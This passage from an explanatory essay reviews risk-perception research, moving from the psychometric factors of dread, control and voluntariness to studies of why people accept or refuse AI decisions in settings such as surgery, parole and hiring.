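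|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | .89 | .03 | .64 | .65 |
| Immediate to delayed | .70 | −.45 | .83 | −.18 |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | .88 | −.39 | .98 | .03 |
| Known to unknown, for science | .88 | −.28 | .85 | −.10 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | −.83 | −.24 | −.34 | −.88 |
| New to old | −.87 | .14 | −.88 | −.31 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | .62 | .55 | −.18 | .85 |
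| Common to dreaded | .67 | .60 | −.20 | .90 |
| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | .11 | .91 | −.70 | .67 |

The two factors help explain why people see nuclear power as riskier than X-rays. In 2013, people rated nuclear power 5.28 for dread and 5.97 for killing many people at once, compared with 2.49 and 2.01 for X-rays. They considered both well known to science, with ratings of 2.47 and 2.32. Perceived risk was 64 for nuclear power and 20 for X-rays. The two technologies differ greatly in dread but little in scientific uncertainty.

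The same was broadly true of the whole list. Hazards that scored higher on the dread factor seemed riskier, but those that scored higher on the unknown factor seemed less risky. People saw familiar hazards such as handguns and smoking as very dangerous, and food colouring as mysterious but fairly harmless. Together the factors accounted for 60% of the differences in average perceived risk, but only 21% of those in acceptable risk. A theory can therefore predict fairly well which hazards people call risky, but predict poorly which ones they want made safer. Refusing to let a machine decide is closer to wanting a hazard made safer than to calling it risky.

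### Where do control and voluntariness belong?

The place of control and voluntariness in this scheme varies between studies. In 1978 both were associated mainly with unknown risk. By 2013 a lack of control was associated mainly with dread, and involuntariness was split almost evenly between dread and unknown risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber point out that Slovic's studies in the 1980s had also grouped both with dread, as many later summaries do.

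Part of this movement may be an illusion. A factor is a direction through the data, and a new set of ratings can rotate that direction without much changing how the scales relate to each other. We can check by estimating the correlation between two scales in 1978, multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. For control and dread, this gives (−.83 × .67) + (−.24 × .60), or about −.70. Fox-Glassman and Weber report a correlation of −.70 between the same two scales in 2013.

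So people dreaded the hazards they couldn't control just as much in 1978 as in 2013, although the loadings seem to show control moving from one factor to the other. The same calculation for voluntariness and dread gives .61 in 1978, compared with a reported .39 in 2013. If anything, involuntary exposure and dread had become less closely related, but with only 30 hazards the difference could be chance. A researcher who wants to know whether control matters should therefore use the control ratings themselves rather than a "dread risk" score, which may not include them.

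The effects of control and choice are hard to separate because the two tend to go together. In 2013 the correlation between the involuntariness and controllability scales was −.80. People can decide whether to go skiing and can ski carefully, but they can't choose or control a nearby nuclear power station. Few ordinary hazards are ones that people choose but can't control, or control but didn't choose, so comparing ordinary hazards can't easily show which of the two matters.

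The evidence that hazards seem riskier when they are involuntary or uncontrollable is surprisingly weak. In 1978 the correlation with perceived risk was .08 for voluntariness and −.04 for controllability, both close to zero. In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber used all nine scales at once to predict perceived risk. With the other scales held constant, each step towards "involuntary" added about 10 points of perceived risk, as Starr might have expected. But each step towards "controllable" added about 15 points, although under the usual theory control should make a hazard seem safer. Estimates from nine overlapping scales and 30 hazards are unstable, so I wouldn't reject the usual theory because of them.

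The more involuntary an item was in 2013, the more people thought it benefited society. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that societies impose a technology on everyone when its benefits are large, as with electricity. If so, comparing voluntary hazards with involuntary ones partly means comparing less useful hazards with more useful ones, which is another reason to doubt any simple ratio between the two.

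*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), a more recent study from the State University of New York at Buffalo, covers Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Dread, catastrophe and death formed one factor for all four, while what the public and scientists don't know consistently belonged to a second. For two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor.

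Fischhoff and colleagues averaged the ratings for each hazard and looked for patterns across 30 hazards. This study, unlike the older ones, analysed one hazard at a time, so its patterns reflect only differences between people. The third factor means that people who felt they had little control over a disease or vaccine also tended to think that exposure to it was involuntary, but they did not necessarily dread it more. Uncontrollable hazards can still be the most dreaded ones on a list, even if the people who feel least control over a given hazard aren't the most afraid of it.

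In 2013 people rated surgery 4.58 for dread, second only to nuclear power among the 30 items, and 2.71 for control, where 1 means uncontrollable. They were rating surgery as they knew it. A patient under anaesthetic can't prevent a mistake by being careful, whether a surgeon or a program made the decision to operate. So the dread of surgery, like the high stakes, doesn't explain why a patient would let a surgeon but not software decide on an operation, unless software adds to the dread or takes away some control the patient would otherwise have had.

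### Mistaken beliefs and bad feelings

People might fear some hazards more than others because they overestimate how many people those hazards kill. Slovic and colleagues describe the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge an event to be frequent if they can easily imagine or remember examples of it. In one of their studies, participants learned that about 50,000 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents each year and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. For example, they thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 15 times as many.

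Newspapers may contribute to these errors. Two American papers carried more than three times as many articles about accidents as about disease. With true death rates held constant, the number of deaths each paper reported correlated strongly with people's estimates, at .89 for one paper and .85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues cautioned that the influence may also run the other way, since editors may print what already worries their readers.

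But beliefs about deaths don't match perceived risk very well. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a document that reproduces estimates from research in 1976, gives these annual figures for the United States:

| Hazard | Technical estimate of deaths | League members' estimate | Students' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 150,000 | 6,900 | 2,400 |
| Alcoholic beverages | 100,000 | 12,000 | 2,600 |
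| Motor vehicles | 50,000 | 28,000 | 10,500 |
| Handguns | 17,000 | 3,000 | 1,900 |
| Electric power | 14,000 | 660 | 500 |

The League members thought that motor vehicles killed about nine times as many people as handguns. If people judged risk by deaths alone, they should have rated cars as much riskier, but Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents rated the risk of handguns at 77 and motor vehicles at 50. The comparison is only suggestive, because these respondents were a different group surveyed in a different decade, and they may have been thinking of the danger to each user.

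People worry about nuclear power because of a possible major accident, not the number of deaths in a normal year. Slovic and colleagues found that opponents expected a serious reactor accident within their lifetime, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths. Someone who believes there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people expects an average of 1,000 deaths a year, even if nobody has died yet. That person may be badly wrong about the probability, but they don't need any special aversion to catastrophe to rate nuclear power as riskier than X-rays, because they believe the risk is larger.

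Experts could be wrong too. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the answer, but none of the seven ranges did. For new technologies with no long accident record, the "measured" risk depends partly on expert judgement. Slovic and colleagues declined to call public fears of nuclear power irrational.

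Slovic and others later proposed the affect heuristic, the idea that feelings can produce judgements of risk directly. On this account, people quickly sense whether something is good or bad and consult that feeling when asked how risky or useful it is. A person with a bad feeling about nuclear power will then rate its risks as high and its benefits as low without having worked out either. The affect heuristic relies on how a person feels about the thing as a whole rather than on which examples come to mind, which is the basis of the availability heuristic.

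If feelings drive judgements of both risk and benefit, then the more useful people think a technology is, the safer they should think it is. In reality, risky technologies that survive are often very useful, since otherwise people would have abandoned them. Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson tested this prediction in an experiment published in 2000, in which they told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who learned that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risks, even though they had learned nothing about the risks.

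Neither Fischhoff and colleagues nor Fox-Glassman and Weber found a significant relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit in the 30-hazard studies. But the averages from these studies are a poor test of the affect heuristic, which is about how one person's feeling about a hazard influences their judgments of both its risk and its benefit. In the studies, one group judged the risks and a different group judged the benefits, with instructions to ignore everything else.

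If the heuristic applies to AI decisions, a patient who dislikes a piece of software could also judge it to be less accurate. It would then be misleading to treat doubt and dislike as separate causes of a refusal. Telling the patient how accurate the software is could correct their estimate and improve their feeling about it, or it could fail because the feeling was never based on accuracy.

### Averages and individuals

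Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, thinks the psychometric paradigm has misled people who communicate about risk. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, he argues that the usual scales leave most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, that novelty carries little weight, and that dread has only a weak effect once researchers measure it properly. He is unimpressed that other researchers have repeated the results many times, since nearly all of them used the same method.

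The way researchers measure dread may not separate it from perceived risk. Participants in the 30-hazard studies had to say whether a risk was one that people "have learned to live with" or one that they dread at the level of a gut reaction, which is close to asking how bad the risk seems. If people rate a hazard as both risky and dreaded, dread may have made it seem risky, or the two ratings may express the same opinion. A correlation between the ratings can't distinguish these possibilities, but an experiment could if it made a hazard more frightening without changing anything else about it.

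Sjöberg also objects that averaging over people exaggerates how much the scales explain. Suppose each person's dread rating for a hazard combines a part shared with other people and a personal part, and the personal part has three times the variance of the shared part. Suppose their ratings of its risk divide the same way, with the same shared part but an unrelated personal part. Across individual answers, dread and risk then have a correlation of 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or .25, so dread accounts for about 6% of the variation in perceived risk.

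Averaging 75 people's ratings of each hazard mostly cancels out the personal parts, reducing their variance from 3 to 3 ÷ 75, or 0.04. The correlation rises to 1 ÷ 1.04, or .96, and dread seems to account for 92% of the variation, although nobody's opinion has changed. The 92% figure describes the average ratings of hazards and greatly overstates how well dread predicts what a particular person thinks.

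This mistake is easy to make with the real data. Fox-Glassman and Weber's nine scales accounted for 82% of the variation in average perceived risk, after a correction for the number of scales. But their figures for agreement imply that two randomly chosen respondents' rankings of the 30 risks would have a correlation of only about .35. The researchers warn that averages lose individual detail and probably make people's judgements look more consistent than they are.

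Defenders of the paradigm can reply that averages are right for the question it was meant to answer. Fischhoff and colleagues wanted to know why the public treats nuclear power differently from X-rays or bicycles. Because that question is about hazards, personal quirks are irrelevant, and averaging is a sensible way to remove them. The reply is sound for that question, and the stable rankings from 1978 to 2013 suggest that the averages capture a shared opinion.

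Whether Sjöberg or the defenders are right therefore depends on what one wants to explain about AI. Average ratings of dread, control and voluntariness are a reasonable place to start when explaining why people as a group resist software in parole hearings more than in spam filters. They are much less useful for explaining why one patient lets a program decide and another on the same ward refuses.

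## How does AI score on dread, control and voluntariness?

Studies that apply the psychometric paradigm to AI usually measure how risky and how useful people think it is, and seldom measure dread, control or voluntariness directly. Some researchers take AI's profile on these traits as given. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association with Community* (2026), which compares attitudes to AI and to road safety, describes AI as "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability". That may be true of AI in general, but a prisoner whose parole depends on an algorithm can't ignore its output the way a cook can ignore a chatbot's recipe.

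### AI as one hazard among 1,004

The Basel Risk Norms are the largest set of psychometric ratings so far. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, asked 1,506 people how risky or safe they considered items from a list of 1,004, which includes AI, nuclear energy and vaccination. Another 2,360 people rated the same items on the nine scales from the 1978 study. The article analyses the list as a whole and gives no separate scores for AI, so it doesn't show whether people dread AI more than nuclear energy, or feel less control over it than over vaccination. The ratings also predate ChatGPT, which was released shortly after data collection ended in October 2022.

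Older studies found that dread and unknown risk were separate factors, but across 1,004 hazards a single dimension explained most of the variation and correlated .82 with perceived risk. Newness and unfamiliarity belonged to that dimension at least as much as to the second one. If people find AI both new and dreadful, ratings like these may not separate the two reactions. The nine scales together predicted 82% of the differences in average perceived risk. Adding a model of the words people associate with each hazard raised this to 91%, so the scales don't capture everything that predicts perceived risk.

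Even perfectly accurate scores for "artificial intelligence" could not explain why people accept some uses of it and refuse others. If the average dread of AI is 5 out of 7, that score is the same whether the AI is used for a recipe or a parole hearing. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that one- and two-word items are poorly suited to capturing the context of a risk. Researchers need ratings of many different uses to explain why acceptance varies.

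### Risk and benefit across 71 uses

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 German adults, chosen to match the population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. Each person judged 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI will do within ten years. They rated how likely each development was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average statement scored 35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for overall value.

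Brauner and colleagues then used the average risk and benefit of each statement to predict its average value. Leaving out a small constant, the result was:

**value = 0.71 × perceived benefit − 0.50 × perceived risk**

A use that people rated 10 points more useful was about 7 points more positive, and one they rated 10 points riskier was about 5 points more negative. Together, risk and benefit accounted for 96% of the differences in value between statements. People's views of how likely a development was had no significant effect.

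For *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts to rate the same statements. The table shows some of the public's ratings next to the experts'.

| "In 10 years, AI…" | Public: risk | Public: benefit | Public: value | Experts: risk | Experts: benefit | Experts: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| carries out medical diagnoses | 21 | 32 | 16 | 5 | 54 | 61 |
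| decides on medical treatments | 46 | 6 | −15 | 13 | 55 | 39 |
| flies airplanes autonomously | 37 | 14 | −7 | −13 | 49 | 44 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 58 | −30 | −46 | 56 | −2 | −22 |
| administers justice | 65 | −26 | −43 | 40 | 22 | −12 |
| determines warfare | 66 | −23 | −51 | 72 | 1 | −45 |
| decides about our death | 51 | −43 | −51 | 24 | −25 | −58 |

The first two rows show a small version of the gap. The public rated the value of AI that diagnoses at 16 and of AI that decides on treatment at −15, a fall of 31 points. Perceived benefit fell by 26 points, which accounts for about 18.5 points of the fall in value (0.71 × 26). Perceived risk rose by 25 points, which accounts for another 12.5 (0.50 × 25). The equation therefore predicts the whole fall, with the larger part due to lower perceived benefit, which a theory based only on fear would leave out.

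Dread doesn't explain the order of the risk ratings very well either. An airliner without a pilot could kill hundreds of passengers who have no control over it, so it should score high on dread. Yet people rated it much less risky than AI that decides on hiring, where deaths are rare. They even rated hiring as riskier than AI that "decides about our death", possibly because the question was about personal risk and they thought AI was unlikely to be making decisions about death within ten years. But they did expect pilotless aeroplanes by then, so this can't explain why those were rated less risky than hiring. Brauner and colleagues didn't measure dread, so the ratings only hint that something else makes people wary of AI in hiring.

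The 96% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the same people gave all three ratings, one after another, to a phrase of a few words. If the affect heuristic is right, someone who dislikes the sound of AI in court will rate it as risky, useless and bad, and the equation will then predict one expression of that dislike from the other two. People who saw more risk in AI did tend to see less benefit (a correlation of −.64). The averages also hide disagreement, as they did for the older hazards, because each one combines about 230 people's answers.

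Brauner and colleagues asked one question about control. When asked what the main aim of AI governance should be, 45% of people chose human control and supervision, followed by 13% who chose transparency. But this question doesn't measure perceived control in the psychometric sense, because a patient may have no personal control over a diagnosis and still want a doctor to have some.

### Experts see more benefit

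The experts rated the average statement as less risky than the public did (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). They also gave risk less weight. When Brauner and colleagues compared people rather than statements, benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public (0.70 against 0.36) and about three times as much for the experts (0.62 against 0.20). These ratios depend on the method. The correlations they report across statements imply about 1.5 for the public and 1.8 for the experts.

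For medical decisions, experts and the public differ most in how much benefit they see. The experts thought AI would be just as useful for deciding on treatment as for diagnosis, while the public thought it would be far less useful for treatment. The public may be wrong about what the software can do, or patients may value something about a doctor's decision that the experts overlooked.

Even the experts' overall rating fell by 22 points between diagnosis and treatment, although they saw the same benefit and only slightly more risk. If that fall is real, something other than risk and benefit caused it. But it could easily be chance, because only about 25 experts rated each statement. The researchers also used a convenience sample of experts, recruited partly through their own contacts, and people who build AI for a living have reasons to think well of it. Yet the experts were more negative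 than the public about AI deciding about our death, and much more negative about AI supervising people in public places (−51 against −22).

### Dishonest, unnatural and unaccountable

People can object to a use of AI without thinking it dangerous or useless. For example, someone might think that having a chatbot write their love letters is harmless and convenient, but dishonest. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested whether moral qualities such as dishonesty help predict what people accept.

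A pilot survey of 120 Americans covered 88 uses of AI and 12 possible moral considerations. Five of these predicted acceptability best: whether a use is risky, creates benefit, is dishonest, is unnatural or reduces accountability. In the main study, 589 American adults each considered 12 uses from a list of 100, which ranged from having a romance with a robot to letting AI determine criminal sentences. For each use, they ticked whichever of the five qualities applied, then rated it from "completely unacceptable" (1) to "completely acceptable" (7).

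Together, the five qualities predicted the average acceptability of the uses very accurately, including for uses the researchers had left out of the calculation. Eriksson and colleagues also describe the qualities as relatively independent of one another, so "dishonest" and "unnatural" are not just other words for "risky".

This doesn't necessarily contradict the German survey, where risk and benefit left only 4% of the differences to explain, because the two surveys used different questions. Germans rated whether a development would be positive or negative, which is close to asking whether its benefits exceed its risks, while Americans rated whether it was acceptable, which is a moral question. The answer options also differed. A German respondent who worried that nobody would answer for an AI's mistakes could express this only by calling the AI risky or useless, whereas an American could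 tick "reduces accountability". So the German results don't rule out moral objections. But although all five qualities together predicted the American answers accurately, that doesn't by itself show how much the three moral ones add to risk and benefit.

Dread, control and voluntariness are not among the five. Their absence is only weak evidence against them, because Eriksson and colleagues took their 12 candidates from moral psychology and earlier research on AI, not from the nine psychometric scales. Reduced accountability may be the most relevant of the five to AI that has the final say. A family knows whom to blame for a surgeon's fatal mistake, but if software makes the mistake, the hospital, the developer and the doctor who trusted it can all blame one another.

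Differences between uses accounted for 37% of the variation in individual ratings, and the other 63% came from differences between people or from chance. As with the psychometric scales, the five qualities therefore predict which uses will meet resistance better than they predict which people will resist.

### Taking control away in an experiment

To show that having less control over AI makes people see more risk in it, researchers have to vary the amount of control and keep everything else the same. Rahman, Babiker and colleagues came close to this in *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI* (2026), which surveyed 316 adults from the UK and 323 from the Arab Gulf states online in late 2023.

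They wrote four short scenarios. Two were about a cleaning robot, whose mistakes do little harm, and two were about a smart car, whose mistakes can be serious. In one version of each, a person had to guide the machine, and in the other it operated more or less by itself. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how far they were concerned about risks and how far they expected positive changes. These were the averages:

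| Scenario | UK: risk | UK: positive change | Gulf: risk | Gulf: positive change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot, person guides it | 2.60 | 4.17 | 3.42 | 4.66 |
| Cleaning robot, operates alone | 2.63 | 4.66 | 3.35 | 4.85 |
| Smart car, person guides it | 4.44 | 3.68 | 4.06 | 4.47 |
| Smart car, operates alone | 5.16 | 3.20 | 4.26 | 4.44 |

British participants thought an autonomous cleaning robot was barely riskier than a human-operated one (a rise of 0.03), but they rated a driverless car 0.72 points riskier than one with a driver. Automation also made the robot seem more beneficial and the car less so, by about half a point each. The result for the car resembles the German pattern for medicine, where AI seemed riskier and less useful when it decided on the treatment. In the Gulf sample, automation raised the car's perceived risk by only 0.20 and hardly changed its perceived benefit.

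Rahman and colleagues focused on how the ratings relate to one another and did not test these differences in averages. Judging by the sample sizes and the spread of the answers, the British result for the car is much too large to be chance, but the Gulf result could have arisen by chance. So losing control can matter a great deal, though perhaps only when the stakes are high, and not equally everywhere.

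The experiment is flawed because every high-stakes scenario involved a car and every low-stakes one involved a cleaning robot. British participants may dislike giving up control when lives are at risk, or they may just enjoy driving. The researchers also didn't ask participants how much control they felt they had, or vary voluntariness across the scenarios.

Participants also rated their ethical concern from 0 to 10. Rahman and colleagues' coefficients suggest that perceived benefits strengthen the link between risk and ethical concern when the stakes are high, although the paper concludes that benefits weaken it. Among British participants judging the self-driving car, each extra point of positive change went with 0.83 points less ethical concern for those who saw an average amount of risk, but only 0.51 points less (−0.83 + 0.32) for those who saw one point more risk than average. If the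 same pattern holds in hospitals, advertising the benefits of surgical software will reduce concern least among the patients who are most afraid of it.

Rahman and colleagues report that Klein and colleagues (2024) varied an AI's autonomy and impact, and found that each affected trust and perceived risk. Brauner and colleagues describe an experiment by Liehner and colleagues (2021) on handing morally sensitive tasks to machines, in which trust depended on the context and on how likely the machine was to make an error.

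### One model, three uses

As a hypothetical example, suppose a program estimates how urgently someone needs surgery and makes the same number of errors wherever people use it. A patient could consult it at home, a doctor could consult it during an appointment, or a hospital could let it set the order of the surgical queue without anyone's approval.

| | Patient consults it at home | Doctor consults it | It sets the surgical queue |
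|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | High: the patient chose to ask | Lower: the doctor chose, and the patient may not know | Very low: the patient needs the operation and the hospital chose the method |
| Patient's control | High: they can ignore the answer or ask someone else | Some: they can question the doctor | Very little, unless they can appeal |
| Dread | Usually low: it feels like looking something up | Moderate: the illness is now a medical matter | High: they may get worse while they wait |
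| Visible benefit | An immediate answer | Hard to see, since the doctor gives the advice | Mostly for other patients and the hospital |

All four rows lead to the same prediction. If acceptance depends on dread, control, voluntariness and visible benefit, people should be happiest with the program at home, less happy when a doctor uses it, and least happy when it sets the queue. Most would then accept "AI in medicine" if the phrase made them think of the app on their phone, and reject it if they thought of the queue.

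But the same error rate can be more dangerous in some uses than in others. Suppose the program underestimates the urgency of 4 patients in every 100. At home, perhaps half of those patients see a doctor anyway, so 2 in 100 go without care they need. A doctor using the program might notice three of the four errors, leaving 1 in 100. When the program sets the queue, nobody checks, and all 4 wait too long. A patient who refused only the queue might be doing so because it is the most dangerous of the three uses, not because of any special psychology of risk.

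The useful comparison is therefore between using the program at home and having a doctor use it. Someone who cared only about the chance of harm would prefer the doctor to use it, since that is safest, and so would someone who wanted a professional to be accountable. Someone who cared mainly about their own choice and control would prefer to use it at home. The Annenberg survey found that many people trust AI health information they look up, while about half are uneasy about their doctor using AI, which fits a concern for choice and control slightly better. The hospital patients overwhelmingly wanted doctors to make the final decision, which fits a concern for safety or accountability. Neither survey described the same program in both settings, so they can't settle which concern matters more.

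A difference in visible benefit could produce a gap even if the danger were equal. If extra checks made the queue as safe as the doctor's use of the program, and patients believed this, they might still rate the queue 20 points less useful because the time it saved went to other people. The German weights would then predict that patients would value the queue 14 points less overall (0.71 × 20). This assumes that perceived benefit causes people to value a use more, which the survey didn't establish.

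### Separating choice from control

Much of the research on perceived AI risk only collects ratings. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), which has a typical design, participants rate the risk of ten applications and their willingness to adopt each one. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* covers 64 studies of AI built for specific tasks. According to Brauner and colleagues, its main findings are that familiarity and trust go with lower perceived risk, and privacy concerns with higher. But a person who trusts an AI system may also feel more in control of it and be more likely to have chosen it, and ratings alone can't separate trust, control and choice.

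Choice and control were hard to separate for the older hazards, but a hospital can offer patients either one without the other. Researchers could describe the surgical queue to four groups of people:

- Patients choose whether the program or a doctor ranks them, and can challenge the result.
- Patients choose, but the result is final.
- The hospital puts everyone in the program's queue, but patients can challenge the result.
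- The hospital puts everyone in the program's queue, and the result is final.

Every group would read that the same small number of patients wait too long, even after any challenges are counted. Otherwise, the right to challenge would also make the queue safer, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of control from the effect of lower risk. About 800 people would be enough to detect a 10-point change in refusals from either choice or control. The researchers would also need to ask how much control people felt they had, because a patient who expects the hospital to reject every challenge gains very little from the right to make one.

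## Why do people reject a machine's life-or-death decision even when it turns out well?

Experimenters can keep the outcome of a decision the same and change only who makes it. If people still object more when a machine decides, a worse outcome can't be the reason. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, used this method in several of their nine online studies of people from the United States and Canada. Typically, each participant read about either a machine or a human making a life-or-death decision. They then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it is appropriate for this decider to make such decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them. The psychologists reversed the last rating and averaged all three into a permissibility score.

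The first two studies, on driving and parole, left the outcome open, so participants could assume that the machine would decide badly. The third described Jason, a child who was hit by a car and is probably paralysed. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate, and Jason dies. In the fourth study, a colonel or a computer fires a missile at a terrorist but kills four children on their way to school. The fifth added a version in which the missile kills the terrorist and causes only minor injuries to civilians. In the sixth, Jason's operation succeeds.

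| Decision | Machine | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, outcome unknown | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.53 |
| Parole, outcome unknown | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.62 |
| Surgery, the child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.90 |
| Missile, four children die | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.28 |
| Missile, average of good and bad outcomes | 1.90 | 3.53 | 1.63 |
| Surgery, the child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.72 |

People found both the doctor and the machine more acceptable after a good outcome, but they still rated the machine lower. They even rated the machine whose decision cured Jason slightly lower than the doctor whose decision killed him. However, these two ratings come from separate studies with different wording. Participants in the study where Jason died read that HealthComp was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", while those in the study where he recovered read nothing about its feelings. This could explain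 why the difference between the doctor and the machine was slightly smaller after a success.

It can be rational to reject a decision-maker even after a success. People who disapprove of drunk driving don't change their minds when one drunk driver gets home safely. Suppose a participant thinks it equally likely that HealthComp is right 60% of the time or 90% of the time. After one success, the probability that it is right 90% of the time rises only from 50% to 60% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)). The participant still has good reason to doubt it, especially since the questions asked whether it should make "these decisions" in general. So the sixth study shows that people don't judge a machine by a single result, but it can't show that they would refuse one they believed to be safer than a doctor.

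### Thinking and feeling

Bigman and Gray thought that people object partly because machines seem to lack a complete mind. They based this on mind perception, which is how far people see a being as able to think (agency) and to feel (experience). *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) summarises earlier research showing that people see humans as high in both, and machines as having moderate agency and very little experience. Participants in the parole study similarly rated the human committee 3.88 out of 5 for agency and 3.70 for experience, and the computer 2.73 and 1.20.

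Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis to test whether these perceptions explain the objection. They estimated the difference in permissibility between the machine's decision and the human's, then calculated how much of it remained after adjusting for the ratings of mind. Their coefficients imply that agency accounted for 0.78 of the 1.60-point difference in the parole study and experience for 0.18, leaving 0.64 unexplained. In the first missile study, experience accounted for more (0.86) than agency (0.20), but participants had read that the computer lacked compassion. When the psychologists repeated the study without that remark, agency accounted for 0.42 and experience for 0.54.

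Mediation is fairly weak evidence about causes. Someone who hates the idea of a computer granting parole may rate it low on everything, including its ability to plan. Nearly everyone also rated the committee high on experience and the computer close to the minimum, so a participant's rating of experience mostly shows whether they had read about people or a machine. Humans differ from machines in many other ways, such as having a professional licence to lose, and any of these differences could produce similar results.

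Researchers get stronger evidence when they change the suspected cause themselves. In their eighth study, Bigman and Gray played 240 people a recording of HealthComp. One group heard a flat computer voice describe itself as having no emotions, and the other heard an expressive voice describe itself as able to feel. The expressive voice raised ratings of experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility ratings rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

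Bigman and Gray suggest that an emotional machine also unnerves people, and that this cancels out the benefit of seeming to have a mind. But the experiment may have been too weak to show the benefit. In the study where Jason died, permissibility ratings were about 0.26 points higher for each extra point of experience, so a gain of 0.81 points in experience should have raised permissibility by about 0.21. The actual increase was 0.14, with a margin of error of about 0.28, which is consistent with both the theory and no effect. Even with the feeling voice, people rated HealthComp's experience about two points below the usual rating for Dr Jones.

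Varying the mind of a human decider was more successful. In an additional study, 485 people read about a Colonel Jones with either a high or a low capacity for thought (agency) and for feeling (experience). Permissibility rose from 2.71 to 3.27 with greater agency and from 2.76 to 3.24 with greater experience. So people care whether a decider can feel, even when the decider is human. The two effects add up to 1.04 points, compared with the 1.63-point difference between the colonel and the computer in the fifth study. The comparison is rough, since people presumably assumed that even a colonel described as unfeeling could feel pain.

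Making machines more human-like can also change how people judge them. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* describes one experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features, and another in which people judged the moral choices of human-like robots more as they would a person's. However, a human-like appearance might make a machine seem more competent or familiar, as well as more able to feel.

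More recent experiments suggest that seeing a mind in a machine can make people feel threatened by it as well as more comfortable with it. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, gave 2,702 people descriptions of an AI as autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Sentience did more than autonomy to make people see a mind in the AI and think that AI deserves moral consideration, while autonomy did more to make them see AI as a threat. People might therefore sympathize with a machine that feels but still not accept its right to decide about Jason. Bigman and Gray called the machine "autonomous" in most of their scenarios, so the word itself may have lowered its ratings.

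### Giving advice instead of deciding

People object much less to a machine that only advises. In their seventh study, Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide on Jason's operation. Only 4 chose the machine, HealthComp. The other 96 wanted the doctor, Dr Jones, to decide, 64 of them with advice from HealthComp. Laws requiring human review would suit most of these people, though not the 32 who wanted no machine involved.

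Patients who approve of doctors working with AI may still think less of their own doctor for consulting it. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reviews experiments with inconsistent results. In some, people accepted a doctor's decision just as readily when AI had contributed to it, while in others they thought the doctor less competent, empathetic or trustworthy.

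### Judging a machine alone or beside a doctor

Participants in the earlier studies did not know how often HealthComp was right. The ninth study gave participants success rates in two experiments. In the first, 201 people chose whether Dr Jones or HealthComp should decide on the operation. Only 7% chose HealthComp when both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%.

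In the second experiment, each person rated only one decider, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. The success rate did not significantly affect permissibility ratings, which averaged 2.49 for HealthComp and 2.94 for Dr Jones across both rates. The expert machine scored 2.63 and the average doctor 2.94, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

Psychologists call the first arrangement joint evaluation, because people judge two options side by side, and the second separate evaluation, because they judge one option alone. Some facts are hard to use without a comparison. A success rate of 95% sounds good but doesn't show how many patients would do worse with someone else. When the options are side by side, people can easily see that choosing Dr Jones over the machine means accepting 25 failures in every 100 cases instead of 5.

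That can't be the whole explanation, because the people who judged one decider also read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, though they didn't have to use that comparison. They also seem to have ignored success rates for humans. The average doctor scored 2.94, the same as average and expert doctors together, so extra skill apparently didn't raise Dr Jones's score. If the groups were about equal in size, the average machine must have scored about 2.35, so expertise may even have helped the machine a little. This experiment therefore doesn't show that people care about accuracy in doctors but not in machines.

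The two experiments also used different questions, about which decider to choose in the first and whether one decider should have the job at all in the second. Someone could think it inappropriate for a machine to decide about Jason and still choose it over a doctor who fails five times as often. Part of the apparent change of mind may therefore come from the change in question rather than the comparison.

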